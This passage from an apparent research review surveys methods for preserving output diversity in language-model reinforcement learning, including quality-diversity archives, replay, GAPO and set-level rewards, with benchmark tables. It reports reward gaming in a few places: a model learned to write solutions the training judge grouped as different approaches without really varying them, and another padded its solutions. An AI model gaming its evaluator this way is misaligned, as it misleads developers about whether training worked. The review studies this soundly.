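4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

For metaphors about time, the features might be whether the metaphor portrays time as a person or a thing, and whether its tone is gentle or grim. The grid then has four cells.

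| New metaphor | Cell | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | Thing, gentle | 0.9 | Fills the cell | 0.9 |
| Thief | Person, grim | 0.7 | Fills the cell | 1.6 |
| Stream (altered river) | Thing, gentle | 0.8 | Discarded | 1.6 |
| Teacher (altered thief) | Person, gentle | 0.5 | Fills the cell | 2.1 |
| Nurse (altered teacher) | Person, gentle | 0.6 | Replaces the teacher | 2.2 |

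The algorithm keeps the teacher metaphor but discards the better stream metaphor, because each metaphor competes only with the current occupant of its own cell.

The last column is the QD score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define as the sum of the best quality found in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. As *GAE* (2026) notes, the score never falls during a search, since a solution leaves the archive only when a better one replaces it. (This assumes that no quality is negative.)

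The QD score measures a whole set, with diminishing returns, so it could serve as a set-level reward. In a group with the river, the stream and the thief, leave-one-out credit would be 0.1 for the river, 0 for the stream and 0.7 for the thief. The two approaches therefore differ more in what they compare a set with and how they use the result than in how they can score it.

### What an archive does differently

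A set-level reward usually compares answers only within one group. If the thief is rare, the reward makes it more common, and once the river becomes rare, the reward favours the river again. Mouret and Clune describe such "cycling" in populations that seek novelty without an archive. Small training steps may instead let a language model settle into a balance, but the reward keeps no record of which ideas the model has already tried.

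A training method can keep a record of past answers without using a grid. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) give each answer to a mathematics problem a bonus of 1/√N, where N is how many times the model has given that final answer during training. Counting is practical because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. They also tried a penalty for repeats within the current batch, which they point out serves a different purpose. The bonus leads the model to try more answers during training but doesn't guarantee that the finished model's answers will be varied. A model could give one answer for a while, then switch to another, and collect bonuses throughout even though its answers were never varied at any one time. Hu and colleagues' method serves both purposes by comparing each correct solution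 with stored solutions and with the rest of its group.

Archives also keep weak solutions if they are unusual. Under GRPO, a teacher metaphor with a quality of 0.5 would probably score below the group's average, and training would then make it less likely unless a diversity bonus made up the difference. In the archive, it survived and led to the better nurse metaphor. In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, which evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns, the best network from MAP-Elites outperformed the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. They traced the ancestors of four stored networks and found that the lineages often crossed many regions of the grid. Their paper is a preliminary draft, though, and they planned to redo all its experiments.

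MAP-Elites users must choose the features, whereas most set-level rewards rely on embeddings or a judge. This makes explicit what should vary, but a poor choice can hinder the search. Pugh and colleagues described maze robots by which of four directions they mostly faced in each fifth of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. On their hardest maze, searches using these features made less progress towards the goal than a search for quality alone. Searching by final position worked better, even when the QD score counted variety in directions. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten such features would need over a million cells.

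Explicit features can be used without an archive. Fu and colleagues used action types and places visited, but compared attempts only within a group of eight. Training with pairwise distance between the places visited raised the diversity of places by 53% and of actions by 21%. Training on actions instead raised the diversity of places by 17% and of actions by 58%, so the choice of features affected what varied. On a task to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the baseline took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the model trained on places used three different strategies.

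Fu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user forbids certain places. Success rose from 77.1% for the baseline to 85.4%, but it fell slightly on the same tasks without restrictions, from 99.2% to 97.5%. The test covered only 15 tasks, with one training run per method. Still, it shows a use for hand-chosen features, since a developer who knows that places may become unavailable can train specifically for variety in places.

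An archive holds answers to one problem, and a new problem needs a new search, whereas a trained model can apply what it learned to new prompts. Some systems combine archives with trained models. OpenEvolve, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran with their trained model, keeps programs on a MAP-Elites grid and uses a language model to write altered copies of them. *DéjàQ* (2026) fills a grid with practice problems for a model to train on.

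### EliteReplay

*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses an archive to preserve the variety a model already has. It first collects different correct solutions from the model, then keeps training the model on them during GRPO. The task is to turn a question into an SQL database query. For example, a query can find the away team that scored the most goals by looking up the highest number and selecting the matching team, or by sorting the matches by goals and taking the first. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on the test database.

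The archive uses 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions in BIRD, a collection of questions about real databases. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B-Base wrote eight queries per question. A larger model, the labeller, used examples of the correct queries to list 24 approaches, such as joining tables and then filtering, or checking whether a related record exists. Each question has its own grid, and a query's cell depends on its approach and on structural features such as joins and subqueries.

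In each of eight rounds, the search picked eight target approaches per question, giving priority to those not yet in the archive. It prompted the untrained model with an earlier correct query and a request for a new one that used the target approach. A correct query filled an empty cell or replaced a longer query, so "quality" here means being correct and short.

The search produced 72,000 candidates, of which 38,139 were correct. The number of occupied cells across all questions rose from 1,132 after the first eight queries to 2,708 at the end. Moussa and colleagues kept 1,500 queries, covering 780 questions, for training.

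Training then minimises

loss = (1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · replay loss

The replay loss is the average negative log-probability per token of the archived queries, so lowering it makes those queries more likely. The weight μ is 0.05. Each of the 100 training steps uses 128 archived queries, so each one appears about eight or nine times. The archive stays fixed, and the trained model answers without it.

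A rare answer seldom appears in a sampled group, so it seldom receives credit, and no reward for sampled answers can solve this by itself. The replay loss addresses this problem by raising the probability of an archived answer whether or not the model samples it.

### Accuracy and strategies on BIRD and Spider

Pass@k does not measure whether correct answers differ, so Moussa and colleagues also count strategies. They use fixed rules, not the labeller, to derive each query's strategy from its syntax tree, so the measure is separate from the labels that guided the search. U@k is the expected number of different strategies among the correct answers in k samples. If 100 of 128 queries are correct but all use the same strategy, U@128 is 1. Retention is the share of the untrained model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces, on questions where the untrained model had at least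 two.

The baselines were GRPO, SetPO, MaxRL and DPH-F. MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions, and DPH-F penalises drift from the untrained model on questions it already answers reliably. The table gives the best baseline result for each measure. Spider is a second benchmark, with databases that none of the models saw in training.

| Measure | BIRD, best rival | BIRD, EliteReplay | Spider, best rival | Spider, EliteReplay |
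|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | about 56% | 52.5% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| pass@128 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| U@128 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Retention | 39% | 62% | 37% | 60% |

On BIRD, EliteReplay's single-answer accuracy was about three points lower than the best rival's. The untrained model scored 25.3%, so EliteReplay kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning. MaxRL almost matched EliteReplay's pass@128 with a third fewer strategies. At 62% retention, many strategies still disappeared, although a second sample from the untrained model would also miss some of its rarest ones.

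The extra strategies helped with ambiguous questions. For example, "the average earnings across all poker players" could mean averaging the individual earnings or looking up an average already stored in the database. On 500 such questions from the AmbiQT benchmark, EliteReplay's 128 answers covered both readings for 27.0% of questions, compared with 14.2% for the best rival method and 4.2% for GRPO. The untrained model covered both readings for 37.0%, more than any of the trained models.

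SetPO is the only set-level reward in the comparison. It retained less than 40% of the untrained model's strategies on both benchmarks, and its pass@128 on BIRD was below the untrained model's. But its diversity credit was again very small compared with its credit for correctness, and it measured similarity with text embeddings, which may not separate SQL strategies well. A stronger set-level reward based on the same syntax trees would make a fairer comparison. DPH-F was also a weak test of staying close to the original model, because it protected only 301 of the 5,000 questions, with one stored answer each.

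### How much does the search itself add?

To separate the effect of the search from that of the replay, Moussa and colleagues built a second archive by sampling the untrained model 72 times per question, without target approaches. They also tried training on the original archive before GRPO instead of during it. All results are for BIRD.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
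| GRPO | – | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Original archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the original archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Replaying ordinary correct samples raised U@128 from 3.0 to 7.4, and the quality-diversity search added another 1.7. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from continued training on the model's own earlier answers, which a developer could do without a grid, a labeller or target approaches. Timing mattered even more, since training on the archive before GRPO had no lasting effect on the number of strategies because GRPO narrowed the model again.

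The search required 72,000 candidates, about 70% of the 102,400 answers that each method sampled during training, and EliteReplay also needs the labeller's work. One rival method, DPH-F, also needed extra sampling, drawing about 40,000 answers from the untrained model before training. Raising the replay weight from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered single-answer accuracy from 53.4% to 50.3%, with little change in pass@128.

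An archive built this way can only preserve what the untrained model can write when prompted, and it needs a reliable check for correctness. SQL has such a check, and its formal structure makes strategies easy to tell apart. Moussa and colleagues used a single base model and trained it only on SQL. EliteReplay also raised the model's pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 28.3% to 35.5%. Moussa and colleagues did not count strategies on MATH-500, and they note that strategies in mathematical reasoning often lack a clear structure to compare.

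## Does set-level training stop mode collapse?

A model trained with a diversity reward can produce more varied outputs than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but still less varied outputs than it did before training. It can also score well on a diversity measure without giving users more ideas to choose from. The teams that developed DQO, DARLING and *Poly-EPO* reported the favourable results for these methods, often using measures close to the training reward. Results are more mixed in tests by other teams and on tasks where we know what the answers should look like.

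### Picking from a list

If a model has to pick one of eight equally good items, and we want variety, each item should come up an eighth of the time. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, trained models towards this target with a method called Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO). For a list of L items, each answer in a group gets

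reward = 1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is the share of the group's valid answers that name the same item. An answer that isn't on the list gets −1.

Suppose the valid answers are Paris, Rome and London, and a group of eight answers contains Paris seven times and Rome once. Each Paris gets a reward of 1 − (0.875 − 0.333) = 0.46, and Rome gets 1.21. The average is 0.55, so GRPO makes Paris less likely and Rome more likely. London gets no reward because it isn't in the group. The target share 1/L adds the same amount to every valid answer's reward, so only subtracting f, the answer's share of the group, pushes the model towards an even spread.

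Invalid answers weaken that effect. With six answers of Paris, one of Rome and one that isn't on the list, the average drops to 0.38. This is below Paris's 0.48, so even Paris becomes more likely.

Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items. They tested each model on ten lists of eight items from categories absent from the training data, asking it to pick an item 100 times per list. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the picks and an even spread, which here runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 0.50 for a model that always picks the same item. Training lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 0.31 to 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.30 and 0.37.

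Before training, the larger model named the same planet all 100 times. After training, its most frequent planet came up 22 times. An even sampler would score about 0.01 on 100 draws, so the trained models still gave some answers more often than others. The smaller model hardly improved on colours (0.26 to 0.22).

GAPO training also increased variety on questions without a list. Anschel and colleagues asked the models for an item from each of ten categories, such as cities, celebrities and films, 500 times per category. The average number of different answers per category rose from 24 to 147 for the larger model and from 29 to 112 for the smaller one. But the starting models had already gone through instruction training, so the comparison doesn't show whether GAPO restored all the variety they had before that.

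On eight creative-writing prompts, the average embedding distance between the larger model's outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41 after training, according to the results table (the text gives 0.15 and 0.39). This measure can miss repetition that is visible in the samples. All ten haikus from the original model were about cherry blossoms, compared with three of ten after training, but every haiku in both sets contained some form of the word "whisper".

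GAPO's reward works well when every valid answer is equally good and a program can detect repeats. City names meet both conditions, but stories and mathematical solutions usually don't.

### Different wording, same approach

Two solutions to a mathematics problem can look different and still use the same idea. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surface-level diversity, such as differences in wording, notation and layout, from approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions use different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (such as coordinates or pure geometry).

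To check that people can apply this definition, the researchers showed 80 pairs of correct solutions to 17 annotators, with two annotators per pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability.

The judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. It made two errors on the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed and ten on the 16 where they had disagreed, so it is reliable only for clear cases.

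The usual measures did much worse. When Lee and colleagues lightly reworded solutions, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, two solutions with the same approach could end up farther apart than two with different approaches, by both embedding distance and shared word pairs. This is partly because correct solutions to the same problem share so much text, such as restated conditions and standard setup steps. The measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at telling two from three or three from four.

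The researchers used the judge to estimate approach coverage, the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions. For example, if 60 of a model's 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a random sample of 16 will include the rarer approach 69% of the time, so the coverage is 1.69.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained for 100 steps with GRPO, DQO and two versions of DIVER, the method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. The first version gives correct solutions a bonus for wording that differs from the others, and the second gives a bonus for equations that no other solution contains. The table shows averages over three training runs. Accuracy is measured on OlympiadBench, and coverage is measured on 150 problems with several known approaches.

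| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approach coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19 | 60.30 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 28.44 | 65.13 | 1.707 |
| DQO | 25.78 | 62.96 | 1.690 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.75 | 66.47 | 1.613 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.31 | 65.23 | 1.753 |

All four trained models had much lower coverage than the untrained one. Coverage varied by about 0.1 between runs of the same method, so none of the diversity rewards was reliably better than plain GRPO. Before training, 16 correct solutions contained 1.30 approaches beyond the first. Of these, 0.71 remained after GRPO and 0.75 after training with the best diversity reward. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, all three diversity rewards led to lower coverage than GRPO (1.51 to 1.57, against 1.76).

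Coverage kept falling with longer training. After 200 steps it was 1.450 for GRPO, 1.453 for the wording version of DIVER and 1.587 for DQO. DQO may have slowed the decline, but this was one run, and the DQO model had also learned less, with a single-answer accuracy of 25.9% compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

The DQO result has two limitations. The quality reward in this test was a correct final answer, and Chen and colleagues had seen their model pad its solutions with that kind of reward. Every version of the smaller model could also solve each of the 150 problems in at least 16 of 64 attempts, so the test provides little evidence about hard problems.

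DIVER's case is clearer because its reward worked as intended. Between steps 25 and 100, the wording of the model's solutions became more varied, but the model used fewer approaches. Pairs of solutions with the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the increase in variety.

A variety of approaches does seem worth preserving. Lee and colleagues prompted models to solve problems by given approaches and built sets of 16 solutions that covered either one approach or four, with the same expected accuracy per solution. Using four approaches instead of one raised majority-vote accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 45.0% to 57.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

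### Rewarding the judge's verdict

An obvious remedy is to reward different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3.5-35B, sort each group's correct solutions by approach during training. Each correct solution got a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of correct solutions in the group that used the same approach. They also tried 1/n and a smoothed version of the square root. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, measured approach coverage.

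| Training | Coverage, training judge | Coverage, separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

The smoothed bonus preserved more approaches than GRPO according to the training judge, but all three bonuses preserved fewer than GRPO according to the separate judge. The model had learned to write solutions that the training judge would put in different groups.

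The result adds to the doubt about *Poly-EPO*'s count of strategies, which also came from the judge used in training. But *Poly-EPO* scores sets instead of giving each solution a bonus, so it may not have the same problem. Counting the strategies with a separate judge would show whether it does.

Using a separate judge still doesn't settle which training method preserves the most variety. When Lee and colleagues repeated their original comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the untrained model was again the most varied, at 2.129, and the trained models scored between 1.71 and 1.79. But DIVER's equation version, which had the highest coverage of the trained models when GPT-5.2 was the judge, now had the lowest.

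### Tasks with countable solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid judges by using tasks where a program can identify each solution. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task:

- **Graph colouring:** complete a colouring so that no two connected points match. Each colouring is a separate solution.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target. Expressions count as the same if they differ only in the order of a sum or product.
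- **Python:** write a function that returns a factor of each of several numbers. Functions with the same outputs count as one solution.
- **MathIR:** solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu. Each sequence of intermediate equations is a separate solution.
- **PantryPlan:** choose ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. Each set of ingredients is a separate solution.

Counting the different correct answers in a sample would confuse variety with accuracy, since a model that is right more often has more chances to give a second solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different:

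PCMD = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is a solution's share of the correct answers, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. If seven of eight correct answers are the same, two picked at random from the eight differ 25% of the time.

Seven frontier models scored very low, with averages equivalent to between 1.17 (Claude Opus 5) and 1.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) equally common solutions per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 attempts right on one level of graph colouring, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. More attempts didn't help much. On Python problems with an average of about 355 valid solutions, 512 attempts found an average of 1.3. These tests cover only finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the narrowing.

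The training experiments do isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three algorithms on five tasks, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. d'Aliberti and colleagues then tested GAPO and SetPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. After training with Dr. GRPO alone, the average PCMD, a measure of diversity, was 0.004 across the five tasks, meaning that nearly all correct answers to a problem were the same. SetPO raised this average by 0.066 and GAPO raised it by 0.225.

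PantryPlan shows how far that is from keeping the original variety.

| Training on PantryPlan | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.00 |
| SetPO | 0.27 |
| Replay of past solutions | 0.56 |
| GAPO | 0.65 |
| Dr. GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 0.93 |

GAPO preserved far more variety than Dr. GRPO, but its score of 0.65 corresponds to about three equally common solutions, compared with eleven for a score of 0.91. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 preserved all the variety, and the model still solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. The penalty worked because the starting model was already varied on this task. On MathIR, the same penalty limited the model to solving 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for replay.

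GAPO also had an advantage over SetPO in this test because it trained on the benchmark's definition of variety, although on different problems. It computed frequencies with the program the benchmark uses to tell solutions apart, whereas SetPO measures how similar texts are in meaning.

SetPO's largest effect was on accuracy. In Python, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 34% to 83%, with little gain in diversity. Under Dr. GRPO, only 1.5% of Python groups contained both correct and incorrect answers, so ordinary training provided almost no learning signal. SetPO's diversity credit may have supplied that signal, as it may have in the mathematics experiments by Li and colleagues.

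D'Aliberti and colleagues propose replay as a remedy. Whenever the model finds a new solution to a training problem, the algorithm stores one example of it, and later updates raise the probability of all stored solutions with equal weight. Their main version, Re:Max, adds replay to MaxRL. Its archive fills from the model's ordinary training samples, without the separate search that EliteReplay uses.

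Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average PCMD from 0.004 to 0.372 and the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 80%. Storing only one solution per problem gave a PCMD of 0.218, so replaying one past success accounts for more than half of the PCMD gain. But even with replay, outputs on MathIR stayed close to a single solution, with a PCMD of 0.018, and replay preserved less variety than GAPO on PantryPlan.

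One experiment tested whether the extra solutions were useful by taking four correct answers to a problem and then withdrawing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. With replay added to Dr. GRPO, at least one of the four answers was still valid 20 percentage points more often in graph colouring and about 10 points more often in PantryPlan. In MathIR the difference was 0.1 points.

### How the measure decides the answer

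Set-level rewards largely prevented collapse in GAPO's lists and reduced it in ModeBench. In the mathematics experiments, they mostly shifted the collapse from the wording of solutions to the approaches used. The results differ because each reward defines a repeat differently. A reward based on wording or embeddings lets the model keep repeating an idea as long as the text changes.

The same choice affects any later test of the model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports three diversity measures for correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The last column shows results for a reward that favours correct answers the model is unlikely to generate.

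| Measure | Before training | GRPO | Reward for unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct equations | 0.592 | 0.382 | 0.412 |
| Distinct word sequences | 0.446 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Embedding distance | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.100 |

The reward for unlikely answers made the model three times as diverse as it was before training, as measured by embedding distance. It recovered only a little of the diversity that GRPO had lost as measured by distinct equations, and it reduced diversity more than GRPO did as measured by distinct word sequences.

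A retest of DARLING in *Forty Shades of Blue* shows a milder version of the same problem. After Qwen3-8B was trained on the kind of data that DARLING's developers used, its average embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.224 to 0.335. But diversity fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.480, when measured with a classifier trained to detect whether one answer implies another. Averaged over four tasks, both measures rose, though the classifier-based score rose only from 0.427 to 0.439. DARLING therefore seems to have made an already trained chat model somewhat more varied, but how much depends heavily on the measure.

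Even a program that counts distinct solutions exactly depends on a choice about which answers are the same. In ModeBench's Python tasks, a factor and its partner, such as 3 and 6 for the number 18, could count as one solution or two. Counting them as one reduced replay's advantage over Dr. GRPO from 0.43 extra solutions per eight attempts to 0.08 on one level, and from 0.42 to zero on a harder level.

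No single measure of diversity agrees best with human labels. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the correlation with human labels ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 across task types for embedding diversity, and from 0.13 to 0.73 for NoveltyBench's classifier. Embeddings often did better than the classifier, but they were a poor measure of diversity in mathematical approaches.

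Human ratings also have a weakness. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people confuse the variety of a set with the quality of its texts. It also proposes, as a minimum standard for automatic measures, that shuffling the words of a sentence or adding nonsense should not raise the score. For stories, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that their judge's labels for genre, style and tone matched people's about 90% of the time, close to the 92% agreement among people. But this only shows that the labels are reliable, and a set of stories could cover every genre and still have the same plot.

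## What does diversity cost in quality?

How much diversity lowers quality depends on how quality is measured. Suppose one model solves the same 60% of problems on every try and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each independent try.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 60% | 50% |
| At least one of two is correct | 60% | 75% |
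| At least one of four is correct | 60% | 94% |
| All four are correct | 60% | 6% |

The first model is better for a user who reads one answer, and much better when four answers all have to be right. The second model is better for a program that can test four answers.

Real training results show the same crossover. *Beyond pass@k* trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems from the TACO dataset. After training on correctness alone, the model solved 29.2% of test problems on the first try and 58.5% within 100 tries. Training on a pass@k objective instead lowered the first-try rate by 3.7 points, to 25.5%, but raised the 100-try rate by 6.2 points, to 64.7%.

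### Why temperature is the baseline to beat

Increasing the sampling temperature T makes a model's answers more varied without training. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model answers "river" with probability 0.90, "thief" with 0.09 and nonsense with 0.01. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The probability of "thief" rises two and a half times, but the probability of nonsense rises sevenfold. In practice the change applies to every token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong.

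A diversity reward has to do better than this free alternative. One can compare the two by plotting the diversity and quality of each model at each setting. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The undominated points form the Pareto frontier, along which more diversity always means lower quality.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from each of two versions of Llama 3 8B. The version without instruction training was more diverse, with 8.13 distinct answers per prompt compared with 2.58 for the instruction-trained version, but its average reward-model score was lower, at 1.28 compared with 7.62.

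If a diversity reward makes a model's outputs more varied but slightly worse, raising the original model's temperature might have given the same trade-off or a better one. Comparing the two models at a single temperature can't rule this out. In tests of Vector Policy Optimization, for instance, a higher temperature more than halved the gap between it and GRPO on one of the two tasks where the researchers tried this.

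In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 for two 7-billion-parameter models that translated and summarised texts. Quality stayed fairly stable up to 1.0 and fell sharply above that. They then built hybrids that combined the lower layers of a model's instruction-trained version with the upper layers of its untuned version. In most settings, the hybrids covered a larger area on a plot of diversity against quality than varying the temperature did, again without any training. Wang and colleagues got a similar benefit by switching between the two versions from word to word, and report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best alternatives that need no training.

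*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* also reports that a higher temperature adds diversity but sharply lowers quality. Choosing the set with the highest determinant from a larger pool gave more diversity with almost no loss of quality. However, the comparison is biased against temperature because it defines quality as the probability the model assigns to its own text, which a higher temperature lowers almost by definition. It also measures diversity with the same determinant that the selection maximises.

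The same method can lower quality on one task but not on another. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) tests a sampler for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The sampler pushes the answers in a batch to differ from one another. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, moderate pressure raised pass@16 without lowering pass@1. On GSM8K's word problems, it lowered pass@1 but raised pass@16 above anything ordinary sampling reached, even at high temperatures.

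Researchers can also compare training methods over whole quality-diversity curves. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares its method with standard fine-tuning across a range of temperatures and reports a better trade-off on three sets of chat prompts.

### A re-test of multiplied rewards

The strongest evidence for a loss of quality comes from Albalak and colleagues, who sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward of quality times average distance lowered its judged quality by only three points, to 87.5 out of 100. They then multiplied the reward by a third factor, deviation, which is an answer's average distance from eight answers that the original model wrote to the same prompt. Deviation can be high without any diversity, for example if the trained model repeats one new idea in every answer.

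With deviation in the reward, judged quality fell to 77.3. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from pushing the model away from its old answers, and only a small part from making its answers differ from one another. Adding deviation also lowered the number of clusters in 64 answers from 37.1 to 33.4.

Albalak and colleagues conclude that weighting quality more heavily does little to change the trade-off between quality and diversity. They raised the quality factor to a power, where higher powers penalise low values more, and retrained the model for each power. Quality scores were 77.3, 76.5, 80.1 and 78.2 for powers of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

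The logistic curve applied to quality scores may explain why. An answer five points above the threshold gets 0.993, and squaring that gives 0.987, so the power has much effect only on answers near or below the threshold. If most answers clear the threshold, good and excellent answers get nearly the same reward at any power, and raising the threshold would have been a stronger test.

Larger groups did not solve the problem either. With 32 answers per prompt instead of 8, quality was 81.5, but with 64, quality fell to 69.1 and the number of clusters fell to 24.5.

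Shorter answers may explain part of the loss. The model trained with deviation averaged 23 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the original model. When asked for a reputed job, it once replied "leadership, vision, execution", and the judge gave that answer 17 out of 100. The judge scores completeness as well as conciseness, so a very short answer can lose points even when its idea is good.

Albalak and colleagues trained a model with DARLING for ten epochs (passes through the data), as in the original recipe, and it did better in tests during training than at the end.

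| Epochs | Quality | Clusters | Quality, with deviation | Clusters, with deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 | 18.1 | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 19.3 | 91.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 94.0 | 26.5 | 92.0 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 94.7 | 25.0 | 93.1 | 29.9 |
| 8 | 94.9 | 22.1 | 91.7 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 20.5 | 88.4 | 28.1 |

Diversity peaked between epochs 4 and 6 and then mostly declined. After four epochs without deviation, or six with it, the model had higher quality and more clusters than the original. By the end of training, it had either almost no extra clusters or lower quality. Choosing a checkpoint after seeing its test scores overstates the method's benefit, but a developer who stopped early would still have gained clusters without losing quality.

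### Varying the hint instead of the answer

Creative priming, a method from Albalak and colleagues, trains only the model that writes hints, called primers. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression, one primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

During training, this model writes eight primers per prompt, and the answering model writes eight answers to each primer. A primer's reward multiplies the quality and deviation of its answers by their distances from one another and from the answers to other primers. Further factors keep the primers themselves sensible, varied and specific to the prompt.

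The table compares the methods, with deviation included in all the trained ones. The last column counts clusters only among answers that exceed the original model's average quality for that prompt and are at least 0.2 away from the nearest of that model's 64 answers.

| Method | Quality | Clusters | Clusters of good, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
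| Quality × distance | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative priming still lowers average quality by almost five points. It produces more clusters than DARLING but has lower quality. Its advantage is clearest in the last column, which suits a user who will discard the weaker answers. It also uses more computation because it generates 64 answers per prompt in training, while the others generate eight. With 64 answers per prompt, the quality-times-distance method scored 9.7 in the last column. Its best score was 15.3, with 32 answers.

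With stronger answering models, the same primers no longer lowered measured quality. GPT-5.4 went from 5.5 clusters to 32.3, and its quality rose from 89.7 to 94.3. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.8 clusters to 18.4, and its quality rose from 91.7 to 95.1.

Prompting alone had less predictable effects. Albalak and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several answers with a probability for each and draws on its less likely ones. The number of clusters in Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs rose from 2.8 to 23.9 with no loss of quality, while GPT-5.4's quality fell from 89.7 to 85.2.

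*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) searches for ten system prompts that make a model behave in different ways, then picks one at random for each answer. A prompt qualifies only if its answers pass a quality threshold. Across three small models and four datasets, a judge's diversity score rose from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. On one dataset, prompts found with a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the larger Qwen3-32B's diversity score by 1.28 and lowered its quality score by only 0.11.

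### Penalising repeated programs

In code generation, a diversity reward can raise the success rate even for a single attempt. *Beyond pass@k* adds a reward for passing tests to a reward, assigned by leave-one-out credit, for low similarity within a group of 32 programs. JPlag measures similarity from the structure of the code, so renaming variables doesn't make a program count as new.

When the researchers removed the correctness reward, diversity rose quickly and the programs stopped working. With both the correctness and diversity rewards, the results on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, depended heavily on how they measured similarity. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B.

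| Added to the correctness reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1 | 85.3 | 90.5 |
| Randomness of word choice (entropy) | 74.3 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 76.3 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
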